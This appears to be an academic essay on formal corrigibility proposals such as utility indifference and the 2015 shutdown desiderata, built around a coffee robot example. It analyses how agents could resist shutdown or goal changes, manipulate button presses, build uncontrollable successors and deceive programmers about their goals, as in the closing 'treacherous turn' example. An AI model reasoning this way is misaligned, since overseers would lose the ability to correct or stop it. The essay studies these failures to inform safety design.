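# What formal corrigibility proposals assume an agent knows about itself

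## What an agent can represent about itself

Corrigibility is an artificial agent's disposition to tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015) because, under the standard theory of rational choice, almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to resist correction and shutdown.

Most formal designs for corrigible agents take the form of a rule for what the agent should maximise. The formulas often refer to the agent itself, such as its expected utility, its uncertainty, or the machines it builds. Whether an agent needs any picture of itself to run on such a formula is a separate question, and it is easy to get wrong because the designer's description refers to "the agent" either way.

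### The expected-utility maximiser

One example of an agent is an office robot that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button on its back. Its *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, such as 10 for a hot coffee on the desk and 0 for no coffee. Its *world model* is its representation of how its actions lead to outcomes, and covers the route to the kitchen, the chance that the milk has run out, and what happens when somebody presses the button. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a function from the whole history of actions and observations to the next action.

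An agent's utility function is distinct from its world model. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argues that an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs do not. For example, a robot could know everything about coffee without assigning it a utility.

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, then makes an observation (which includes whether the programmers have pressed the button), then acts again. The value of a first action *a* is

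E[U; a] = Σₒ p(o; a) · U(a, o, A₂(a, o))

where p(o; a) is the probability of observing *o* after doing *a*, and A₂(a, o) is the second action the agent will take once it has seen *o*.

Suppose the robot assigns a utility of 10 to hot coffee, 9 to slightly cold coffee, and 0 to no coffee. If it goes straight to the kitchen, there is a 30% chance that someone presses the button on the way and no coffee arrives, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it first tapes a cover over the button, the coffee arrives slightly cold, for a utility of 9. The robot therefore covers the button, even though its utility function assigns no value to survival and does not mention the button.

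### Five things the robot might represent

*Self-representation* here means any part of an agent's world model that stands for the agent's own utility function, beliefs, policy or future versions. The baseline is a plain robot with no self-representation. Its world model includes corridors, cups, people and a button, but nothing that stands for the robot as a thing that chooses. The robot still picks actions by computing expected utilities. It can do this without a variable in its world model that stands for those utilities, just as a pocket calculator can add without storing any facts about calculators.

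The first thing the robot can represent about itself is its **future choices**. If the robot can look in the fridge before deciding between the kitchen machine and the café downstairs, the term A₂(a, o) in the formula is its own later choice, worked out for each thing it might see. A robot that represents its future choices has a variable for this, and can predict that it will go to the café if it finds no milk. The plain robot can make the same trip without the variable, because it settles on a complete rule at the outset (milk, kitchen; no milk, café) and its predictions assume that it will follow the rule. The difference matters only if something can change the robot between the plan and the step. If a technician swaps its software at lunchtime, for example, the plain robot still predicts that it will get coffee.

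The robot might also represent **its own estimates of expected utility**. Suppose its estimate is 7 halfway down the corridor. A robot with a variable for that estimate can predict that looking in the coffee tin will raise it to 10 or lower it to 0. The plain robot computes 7, looks in the tin, and computes a new figure, without ever predicting what its estimate will be. Some designs make the robot's payoff on shutdown depend on these estimates, which raises the question of whether the robot must have such a variable.

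An agent can also represent **its utility function as an object that could change**. The robot's utility function is a file on a disk in its chassis, and a technician could edit it so that tea counts for 10 and coffee for 0. The plain robot uses this file in every decision, but its world model doesn't include the file, so it doesn't represent a technician with a laptop as someone who could change its utility function.

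**Uncertainty about the utility function** affects an agent's behavior only if the agent can learn more about that function. Suppose a robot assigns 60% probability to "coffee good, tea worthless" and 40% to the reverse, and the right drink is worth 10. Fetching coffee then has an expected value of 6 and fetching tea 4. If the robot can't learn more, it acts just like a robot with a fixed function that values coffee at 6 and tea at 4. Now suppose either robot can ask the owner, which lowers utility by 1. The uncertain robot asks, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats 6, but the fixed-function robot never does. In a borderline case, the designer gives the robot a fixed function ("bring the owner what she wants") and puts the doubt into its world model as an ordinary fact about the owner. This robot asks just as readily, but arguably nothing in its world model represents its own utility function.

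The last thing the robot can represent is **the designs of successor agents**, meaning any agent, subagent or modified version of itself that it brings about. Suppose the robot writes the software for a trolley that carries cups upstairs. If it represents the trolley's design, it can predict whether the trolley will halt when someone presses the shutdown button. The plain robot represents the trolley only as an object that moves cups when switched on. Under the 2015 paper's criteria, a corrigible agent should create only agents that are also corrigible, and it is hard to see how a robot could aim at that with no variable for what its trolley would do.

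### Definition and representation

A designer's definition can refer to the agent without requiring the agent to represent itself. Suppose the coffee robot's designers want to remove its reason for taping the button, so they require that *on shutdown, the robot shall receive the utility it would have expected had nobody pressed the button.* This requirement refers to the robot, its expectations and a counterfactual about them, but the designers can do the calculation themselves. They work out that an uninterrupted trip to the kitchen is worth 10, and enter 10 in the utility function as the value of stopping after a press. Going straight to the kitchen is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 and taping the button is still worth 9, so the robot leaves the button alone. The change adds nothing to the robot's world model, and the plain robot would behave the same way with this utility function.

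Soares and colleagues do something very close to this in their simplest case, where they set the utility of shutting down equal to the largest utility the agent could get if the button stays unpressed. This maximum is over the agent's own possible actions, and it is a constant.

Their paper also explains that a constant will not work in general, because the designers may not know the relevant expectation when they build the agent, and it may vary wildly once the agent is running. If the kitchen runs out of milk, the normal trip might be worth 2, and a robot that would get 10 if the button were pressed has a reason to get someone to press it. So the number has to be kept up to date. A separate program could do this by giving the robot a table with one figure for each first action open to it. The robot would look up the figure just as it looks up the value of a hot coffee, with no variable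 for where the figure came from. Or the robot could derive the figure from a model of its own expectations. The designer's equation is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the equation which kind of robot is needed.

An agent can also have a detailed model of itself when its goal doesn't mention it. For example, a robot whose goal is "coffee on the desk" may model its own disk drive in detail and guard it closely.

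### The removal test

To test whether a proposal depends on an agent representing a particular fact about itself, one can delete the corresponding variable from the agent's world model, leave its utility function and available actions unchanged, and check whether the agent ever acts differently. If it doesn't, the proposal doesn't depend on that self-representation, even if its definitions mention it.

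To illustrate the test, suppose a robot delivers one coffee a day from Monday to Friday, and its utility is the number of coffees it delivers. On Monday night, a technician will come to change its utility function to count teas instead of coffees. The robot can carry on as usual, or it can skip Monday's delivery and spend the day barricading the office door.

A robot that represents both its utility function and its future choices predicts that it will bring tea after the edit. It expects one coffee if it carries on and four if it barricades the door, so it barricades the door. Removing either the variable for the file or the link from the file to later choices makes the robot assume it will keep fetching coffee. It then expects five coffees if it carries on and four if it barricades the door, so it leaves the door open for the technician.

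An agent with no self-representation may still resist shutdown, depending on how the shutdown button works and how its world model represents the button. Resisting a change of goal requires more self-representation. Suppose the technician is coming to press a button that cuts power to the robot's wheels. To predict the result, the world model needs only the causal fact that no coffee arrives after a press. It needs no variable for the robot's goals, beliefs or policy. Carrying on yields one coffee and barricading the door yields four, so the plain robot barricades, as the other robot does. If the button instead replaces the robot's policy with one that stands still, the world model has to predict the robot's future choices. A plain robot that assumes it will follow its own plan then leaves the door open.

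### Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the classic case for expecting such resistance. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them, including a tendency to protect their utility functions from modification. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, calls the paper "closely reasoned but non-mathematical", so its conclusions depend on the steps of an informal argument.

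Omohundro's argument is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and some of those actions change its own software or hardware. A change that makes it better at its task helps it permanently, but one that shifts its goal, even subtly, will make it act badly from then on, as judged by its present goal. The system therefore has reason to study itself before changing anything, to make its goal explicit as a utility function, and to protect that function. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an added interest in checkers because it would then play less chess.

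Omohundro grants three exceptions to the claim that a system will protect its utility function. The function might refer to its own stored value, so that rewriting it is the best way to satisfy it. It might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the system might add a preference for costly retaliation and show this to an opponent as a deterrent, a case he credits to Carl Shulman. He says all three arise because a utility function is a physical thing. In each case, the system has to represent the function as something it can edit, as it also does when protecting it.

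The argument already assumes a good deal of self-representation. Omohundro states the condition that the system has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". Taken literally, this is too weak. The plain coffee robot models the effects of its actions on doors and cups, but it lets the technician in because it doesn't model how a changed goal would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues, who made the argument precise in a set of theorems, likewise conclude that goal preservation requires an agent that can anticipate the consequences of self-modification. They add that the agent must judge the future by its current utility function.

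Omohundro could answer that he derives self-modelling instead of assuming it. In the 2008 paper, he first derives the drive to model one's own operation from merely seeking a goal, and then turns to the drive to protect the utility function. But the derivation needs the same link, because a robot gains something by studying its own code only if its world model already connects that code with how much coffee it will deliver. A better reply is that capable systems will discover the link for themselves, since the robot's disk drive is part of the office and a good enough model of the office will include it. Everitt and colleagues take this view, holding that a more generally intelligent agent is more likely to find out that it can reprogram itself. That seems right as a forecast of what powerful systems will come to represent, but Omohundro's argument still has to assume the link.

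Self-representation therefore helps create the problem that corrigibility is meant to solve. Soares and colleagues observe that simple agents are easy to shut down with a button, and that difficulties begin once an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers, or building new agents without buttons. An agent can block the button without representing itself, as the robot with the tape did, but building a buttonless successor to escape shutdown takes some self-representation, because the agent must predict how the successor would behave. Soares and colleagues also point out that an agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal still has an incentive to stop them from installing it, because the new goal scores poorly by the old one. For example, a coffee robot that knows its makers intended it to make tea will still barricade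 the door to keep them from changing its goal.

Keeping the agent ignorant of itself may not avoid these problems. Omohundro expects a powerful system to treat any such barrier as a problem to solve. If the system were denied access to its own code, or given an aversion to changing it, it might build proxy agents to run the improved version instead. Ignorance can also limit an agent's capability. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes that a certain kind of reward-maximising agent may never become superintelligent, because an agent that does not model itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

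## Utility indifference, 2010 to 2017

The coffee robot tapes over its button because a press would mean one fewer coffee. Its designers could remove that reason with *utility indifference*, a method that began as a proposal about explosives. They would adjust the robot's utility function to compensate it for a press, so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

### Armstrong's filter

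Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would plan to seize the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do so. Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* presents the same idea with numbers. Defection fails 1% of the time if the AI ignores the observer and 2% of the time if it first takes control of the observer, because the second plan has more steps. An indifferent AI that defects therefore leaves the detonator alone, and the humans can use it.

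The simplest way to get this result is to set the utility of the explosion equal to the utility of defection. But that requires knowing the utility of defection, and Armstrong points out that anyone who knew it would set it to zero or minus infinity instead. He wants a method that works on a utility function nobody understands, so he places a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, between the button and the explosives. With probability p, X = 1 and the signal gets through. Otherwise, X = 0 and it doesn't.

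Armstrong then groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Each group E has a part E₁, where the signal gets through, and a part E₀, where it doesn't. The new utility function v equals the old function u everywhere except in E₁, where

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here ω is a world, and U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by the agent's initial probabilities. The two parts now have the same average, so the agent's decisions before X don't depend on p, and the designers can set p very close to 1.

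An example from the blog discussion shows why the grouping by history matters. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of having a backup copy. It assigns 2 to every world where the signal fails, 2 to being blown up with a backup, and 0 to being blown up without one. A single correction for all worlds adds 1 to both explosions, so they are worth 3 and 1, and their average matches the 2 it assigns to a failed signal. If the AI then learns that it has no backup, being blown up is worth 1 and a failed signal is worth 2, so it has an incentive to stop the signal. Separate corrections for each history prevent this.

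Armstrong doubts that humans could sort all possible worlds into these groups. The AI would be better at it, but he considers it risky to delegate this to a system that is also improving itself. He proves that a coarse grouping is enough as long as the AI can't tell the grouped histories apart, and that the AI can refine the grouping later without invalidating its earlier calculations.

The formula refers to the agent only through the probabilities, which are the agent's own. Each world includes everything the agent does after X, so these probabilities must cover its later actions. Armstrong doesn't explain where that forecast comes from. But once somebody has calculated the averages, v is an ordinary rule that gives each world a number, and a robot with no self-representation can maximise it.

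### Compensation for a change of goal

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) applies the same method to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may manipulate the learning. In Armstrong's example, an agent is split 50–50 between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask its programmers which value is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it currently values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake (currently worth 0.5) or causing three deaths (1.5), for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask.

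The agent's mistake is to judge its future actions by its present values. Judging them by its future values doesn't fully solve the problem. If the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", it gets an expected utility of 1 by asking and 1.5 by staying ignorant. Armstrong derives a condition that rules this out: no action may shift the agent's expected view of which values are correct, even given any particular fact. He says it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this condition.

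This kind of manipulation depends on the agent representing its own later choices. The agent avoids the question because it predicts that the answer will change what it does. If we delete the variable for its later choices, it expects to cause three deaths whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to avoid the question.

Armstrong's alternative is to compensate the agent for the change. When a signal tells it to switch from utility function u to utility function v, its overall function becomes

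U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

where u→v means that the signal gets through, u→u means that a very unlikely random event blocks it, and C is a constant left over from earlier switches. The agent loses what it expects to gain under the new function and receives what it would have expected under the old one. Armstrong proves that it acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch.

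Without Armstrong's rule, the robot in the earlier example barricades the door against the technician because it expects four coffees from doing so and only one from carrying on. The rule credits the robot with all the coffees it would have delivered without the edit, which makes carrying on worth five. The robot therefore leaves the door open, since barricading it is still worth only four.

The plain robot left the door open without any compensation. The added constants can't affect any choice after the switch, and before it they affect only a robot that foresees the switch. For changes of goal, compensation therefore solves a problem that arises only because the robot represents itself. But even the plain robot resists a button that cuts power to its wheels, so that problem doesn't depend on self-representation.

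### The shutdown payoff in the three-step model

Soares and colleagues study the shutdown button in a model with three steps: a first action a₁, an observation o and a second action a₂. The programmers have two utility functions. The *normal utility*, U_N, is a first attempt at stating their goals, and they don't fully trust it. The *shutdown utility*, U_S, rewards shutting down.

The naive way to combine U_N and U_S is to have the agent maximise U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns value c to shutting down after a press and less to anything else. The size of c doesn't affect the preferences U_S gives on its own, but it matters a great deal in the combined utility function.

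As before, the robot can go straight to the kitchen (worth 10, with a 30% chance of a press) or tape over the button (worth 9, with no chance of a press). Suppose it can also ram its owner's desk on the way, which lowers the utility of the trip to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 80%. Its expected utilities are then:

| Payoff for shutting down (c) | Straight to the kitchen | Tape the button | Ram the desk |
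|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | **9** | 5.8 |
| 8 | **9.4** | 9 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | **11.4** |

With these numbers, the robot prevents the press if c is below about 6.7 and provokes one if c is above 10.4. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If an action reduces normal utility and makes a press less likely, the agent prefers it to its default whenever c is below some threshold (Theorem 1). If the action instead makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it whenever c is above some threshold (Theorem 2). They consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

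The safe range also shrinks as the robot loses less utility through manipulation. If it loses almost none by taping the button or ramming the desk, the only safe payoffs are very close to 10, the utility it expects from an uninterrupted trip.

### The correcting term

That expectation changes as the robot goes about its day, so Soares and colleagues replace the constant with a *correcting term*, f. The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does. They choose f to make the expected utility equal in the two cases for every first action:

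E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)

Rearranging gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected if the button had not been pressed. The second is a penalty that cancels the utility it expects from shutting down.

The agent can compute f without circularity, even though the expectations that define f depend on the agent's second action, which depends on U, and U contains f. Because f depends only on the first action, after a press it adds the same amount to the utility of every second action and can't change which one is best. The agent can therefore first find the best second action under U_S for each case with a press, and under U_N for each case without one. It can then compute the two expectations, subtract to get f, and choose the first action.

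After a press, the agent acts exactly as if it were maximising U_S, so it shuts down (Theorem 3). Before the observation, it prefers whichever action has the higher expected U_N given no press (Theorem 4). This is because the expected utility after a press is E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁). The U_S terms cancel, which leaves E[U_N | no press; a₁] with or without a press. The agent therefore won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press. It also won't give up any to make sure that the machines it builds can shut down, a failure discussed in the next section. The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button, and if nobody does, it goes on maximising U_N (Theorem 5).

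Suppose the robot expects 10 from its normal trip if nobody presses the button and 2 from shutting down if somebody does. Then f = 10 − 2 = 8, and a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10. The robot then finds vouchers for nine more coffees, which raises its expected normal utility to 100. If f stays at 8, a press is still worth only 10, and the robot has a strong reason to prevent one. f must rise to 98 to restore indifference. If the robot then loses the vouchers and expects only 3, f must fall to 1. Soares and colleagues make the same point with a lottery win, and note that in longer settings f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

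In the blog discussion, Armstrong objected to any scheme that rewrites an agent's utility function whenever new information arrives. He argued that other people could exploit such an agent through repeated trades, that the agent would remove the scheme when it improved itself, and that it might avoid information that would trigger an unwelcome update. Another participant replied that the function can stay fixed. It can always require that being stopped be worth as much as not being stopped, and only the resulting number changes. The reply seems right for f, because the designers can write down the single rule "8 without the vouchers, 98 with them" before the robot leaves its charging station.

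### What the correcting term requires

The formula for f refers to the agent's expectations and its later choices. As with the simpler payoff, the designers could do the calculations themselves. They would work through the steps above for each first action and give the robot a table of the results.

The designers must use the robot's probabilities, even where their own are better. Suppose they think an uninterrupted trip is worth 10, but the robot has read a notice about a milk shortage and expects 4. With f = 8, a press is worth 10 to the robot, so it will try to cause one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) states, as a condition on all its methods, that the calculations must use the agent's model of the world if it differs from the true one. So whoever fills in the table needs to know accurately what the robot believes, but the robot doesn't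 need to know this about itself.

If the robot's day has many more steps, the table becomes too large to store. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories after ten steps. In practice the robot would have to compute f as it goes. It could run its planner once assuming nobody presses the button, run it again assuming somebody does, and subtract.

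This still doesn't require the robot's world model to include the robot's expectations, any more than computing other expected utilities does. The same is true when the robot plans ahead. To evaluate a route where it might find vouchers, it needs to know that f will be 98 if it finds them, and it can work this out by calculating the value of that branch of the plan.

A robot with limited computing power may need to know more about itself. Suppose its planner tends to estimate 80 when the right answer is 100. If the designers define f using the estimate the planner will actually produce, the robot can predict f correctly only if it knows about this error, which amounts to representing its own estimates. Soares and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming an agent that calculates perfectly.

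The theorems don't require the agent to represent U as its own utility function or as something that could change. The proofs use the probability of each observation given the first action, the two utility functions, and the rule that the agent picks the best second action. None of the probabilities is about the agent's goals. If we delete the variable for the robot's utility-function file, f keeps the same values and the robot makes the same choices. By the removal test, utility indifference works for an agent with no self-representation, at least within the model.

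### Acting on a belief the agent does not hold

Under Theorem 5, the agent behaves like one that believes nobody will press the button, though it may actually put the chance of a press at 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke examine this gap between behavior and belief under the name *effective disbelief*.

They consider an event Z that the agent can't influence, which they call *unriggable* because its probability is the same under every policy. One agent maximises a reward R and acts as if Z were impossible. A second agent has accurate beliefs but receives a constant payoff c whenever Z happens, and R otherwise. Theorem 13 states that the two agents behave identically. For the second agent, the value of a policy is

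P(Z) · c + P(not Z) · (expected R given not Z)

Neither P(Z) nor c depends on the policy, so only the last factor can affect a choice, and the first agent maximises that same factor.

An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will accept a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. An agent that knows the coin is fair, but gets a fixed payoff whenever it lands heads, will accept the same bet because losing it doesn't change that payoff. An observer who saw only the bets couldn't tell the two agents apart.

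Armstrong's 2015 paper gives two reasons not to make the agent falsely believe that the button will never be pushed. That belief is hard to define in basic terms, and planting false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous results. When a participant in the *AI indifference through utility manipulation* discussion suggested giving the explosion a prior probability of zero, Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same. But he worried that the AI might discover the tampering, conclude that humans had made it less effective, and change its own prior. He also worried that it would be left in a strange position if the supposedly impossible event happened. The worry about tampering applies only to an agent that can examine its own beliefs, but the second worry also applies to the plain robot, because it can't update from a probability of zero when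 the event occurs.

The same participant doubted that the method would help much in the explosives case. An AI that ignored the explosives would still avoid alarming the observer, who might have other ways to stop it, so it would appear cooperative until it could survive anything humans tried. Armstrong conceded that indifference might not help much there, but added that the AI might disable the other safeguards first, which would give the humans time.

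Theorem 13 doesn't cover an ordinary shutdown button, because the agent can influence whether somebody presses it. For events like this, one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods makes the reward depend on whether the event would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy. The agent can't influence that counterfactual. The designers pick the default policy, so the agent needs no model of its own policy. The drawback is that humans can no longer steer the agent through actual events.

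### A reward that contains the agent's own policy

Another of their methods refers to the agent more directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert to people who look old enough to drink, and later works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving people with wristbands. If it maximises the sum of the two rewards, it gives everyone a wristband. This earns it an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough.

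The designers want the robot to care only about the door while it is at the door, and only about drinks once it reaches the bar. So at the moment of the switch, they pay it a *corrective reward*:

C = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h)

Here R is the old reward, R′ is the new one, and h is the history up to that point. V\*(R, h) is the most the robot could still have expected under the old reward. V(R′, π_A, h) is what it will get under the new reward by following π_A, which the definition describes as "the agent's own policy". With this corrective reward, the robot's policy is optimal for R before the switch and for R′ after it (Theorem 17). Extra wristbands bring more reward at the bar, but the corrective reward falls by the same amount. A year earlier, Orseau and Armstrong had used similar corrections in learning algorithms meant to ignore interruptions.

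A robot that plans perfectly can have this reward without representing its own policy. After the switch it will get as much of R′ as anyone could, so the designers can replace V(R′, π_A, h) with the maximum possible value, which doesn't refer to the robot's policy. They can't make this replacement if the robot plans imperfectly. Suppose a perfect bartender would earn 6 and this robot, which spills drinks, will earn 4. A correction based on 6 leaves the robot 2 short after the switch, so while still at the door it has a reason to favour situations in which it will spill less. To prevent this, either the designers have to know how the robot will actually behave, or the robot does, if it calculates C for itself.

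Armstrong and O'Rourke admit a weakness in this method, which is that an agent that deleted C "wouldn't gain or lose any expected reward". They don't spell out the reasoning, but the arithmetic suggests what they mean. Say the robot could still have expected 10 under the old reward and will earn 4 at the bar. Then C is 6 and the total is 10. If it changes itself so that it will earn only 1 at the bar, C becomes 9 and the total is still 10. Before the switch, then, the robot has no stake in what it will be like afterwards, and no reason to keep the code that makes the transition work. (This assumes that the robot scores the deletion by its original formula, and that its work at the door doesn't suffer.)

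They repair this by subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward. With only 99% of it subtracted, the robot expects 10.04 if it will earn 4 at the bar and 10.01 if it will earn 1, so it now has a small reason to remain a good bartender. They describe the result as "more stable" and think Theorem 17 would probably still hold, but they don't prove it.

An agent can consider deleting C only if it represents C as an editable part of itself. The plain robot doesn't, so it never considers deleting C. Armstrong saw a similar difficulty in 2010. He thought it "feels evident" that a self-improving AI would replace one indifferent utility function with another, but added that this isn't automatically true. For instance, the AI might raise the utility of defecting in worlds where the random event X never happens.

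### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues found a fault in their own version of utility indifference that does not involve editing code. In their example, an agent is about to see the result of a fair coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails 0. The agent can either watch or build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

By Theorem 4, the agent maximises expected U_N given that nobody presses the button. If it watches, heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value is 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm.

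The agent's calculation is correct. Suppose shutting down is worth 2 under U_S. Then f for building the arm is 10 − 2 = 8. The coin lands heads half the time, and the agent gets 10. When it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets 2 + 8 = 10, the same as for heads.

The same reasoning applies however unlikely the good outcome is, so an agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best. If it can't press the button itself, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that the programmers press it. It also has a reason to remove any mechanism that would shut it down after good news.

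Better self-knowledge would not remove the fault. The agent already knows that the coin is fair, that the arm will press the button half the time, and how much utility f will give. Even if it also had a complete and accurate model of its own utility function, beliefs and future choices, building the arm would still be worth 10 and watching 5. If the agent reflected on its own design, it would judge it by U, and the arm scores highly under U. Removing self-representation doesn't help either, because the plain robot can still model a coin, an arm and a button.

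More self-knowledge might make things worse. If f is updated for every partial history, an agent that has already seen tails gains nothing from a press, so it must commit itself before the toss. A participant in the blog discussion raised this problem for an agent that plans to die if it loses a lottery. Once it has lost, it no longer wants to carry out the plan, so it must bind itself in advance, perhaps by modifying itself. The plain robot needs an arm to bind itself, but a robot that can edit its own policy could do so without one.

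The fault is that f uses the expected value of U_N given that nobody presses the button, and the arm makes an unpressed button a sign of heads. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, and which critics accuse of "managing the news". They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it, but leave the details to later work. f would then use the value U_N would have had if nobody had pressed the button and the coin had landed the same way. After tails that value is 0, so building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and the agent would not build it if doing so reduced utility at all.

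Armstrong's original version avoids the problem differently. It compares worlds where the signal gets through with worlds where a random event blocks it, and the coin lands before either happens. If it lands tails, the outcome is worth 0 whether the signal gets through or is blocked. He gave this answer to the lottery plan in the blog discussion, and the participant accepted it.

But Soares and colleagues point out that Armstrong's version still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, and so accept bad gambles. Suppose the signal gets through 999 times in 1,000, and the robot has vouchers worth 10. A colleague offers it a bet that takes effect only if somebody presses the button. The robot wins another 100 if the signal fails and loses its vouchers if the signal gets through. Under Armstrong's correction, both results are worth 110 to the robot, so it takes the bet and then tries to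 get somebody to press the button, even though it knows it will almost certainly lose the vouchers and be shut down.

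## The 2015 desiderata and the problem of successors

An agent with utility indifference also makes no effort to ensure that the machines it builds will shut down when told to. Soares and colleagues considered this fault harder to fix than the mechanical arm problem. They require a corrigible agent to build only corrigible machines, and this condition requires more of the agent's world model than any of their others.

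### Two lists

Their paper contains two lists of conditions, which are easy to confuse because the fourth item on each is about successors. The first list, the *informal requirements*, describes how a corrigible agent behaves:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
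4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. It therefore creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

The second list, the *formal desiderata*, applies to the narrower problem of a shutdown button. Each item is a condition on the agent's utility function, U:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down once somebody presses the button.
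2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the normal utility, U_N.

The formal list omits repairs and every correction other than shutdown, and it rules out deception only where it would affect whether the shutdown button is pressed. Unlike the informal list, it also requires the agent to do its job.

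Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that both lists concern more than behaviour. Informal requirement 2 concerns what the agent attempts, and the formal desiderata concern its incentives. Their alternative, *shutdown instructability*, refers only to what the agent does and what happens as a result, so people could test for it without access to the agent's internals. But a condition on incentives is not necessarily a condition on self-representation, since the plain robot had an incentive to tape over its button but had no variable representing that incentive.

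### Shutting down and making repairs

Most of the formal desiderata pass the removal test easily. For desideratum 1, the robot has to recognise a button press and know which of its actions count as shutting down. It then stands still because U_S scores that above carrying on. Desiderata 2 and 3 concern how U values actions that make a press more or less likely, and the plain robot can respond to those values as well as any other robot. For desideratum 5, the plain robot already maximises U_N without representing it as its own.

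Informal requirement 1 is less straightforward because it covers changes of goal, for which self-knowledge is more of an obstacle than a help. The plain robot tolerates the technician who comes to edit its utility function, but only because it doesn't foresee what the edit will do. It could also assist, if the designers rewarded it for opening its back panel whenever the technician asks. It would then need to know about the panel and the technician, but not that the disk behind the panel holds its goals. A robot that does know this may refuse to open the panel unless somebody compensates it.

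A robot can repair its own off button without knowing that the button controls something with goals. Suppose a cable behind the button has frayed, so that half of all presses have no effect. To notice and fix this, the robot needs to know about buttons, cables and the current that reaches its wheels. If its utility function assigns value to every working off button in the office, it will fix its own along with the photocopier's. Other safety measures could require more self-knowledge. If the programmers rely on a log of the robot's plans, for example, the robot can discover that the log is wrong only by comparing it with those plans, so it needs a variable for them.

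But knowing how to make a repair doesn't give the robot a reason to make it. Suppose fixing the cable delays the coffee and lowers the value of the trip from 10 to 9.9. By Theorem 4, an indifferent robot won't give up even 0.1 to change the chance of a press, so it leaves the cable frayed. Carey and Everitt likewise note that indifferent agents may have no incentive to preserve equipment that matters only during a shutdown.

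### Deception about goals

The 2015 argument about deception does assume self-representation. An agent that knows its programmers meant it to have a different goal has a reason to resist correction. Soares and colleagues add that it has a reason to make them think it already has the intended goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "treacherous turn", in which the agent behaves as its programmers intended until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

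Suppose the coffee robot's makers meant it to serve tea. They will watch it on Monday and, if it serves coffee, change its utility function that night. If it serves coffee, it gets only Monday's coffee. If it serves tea, it loses Monday's coffee, but the makers leave its utility function alone and it delivers four coffees from Tuesday to Friday. So it serves tea. If we delete the link between its utility function and its later choices, it expects five coffees from serving coffee openly and four from serving tea, so it has no reason to hide its preference for coffee.

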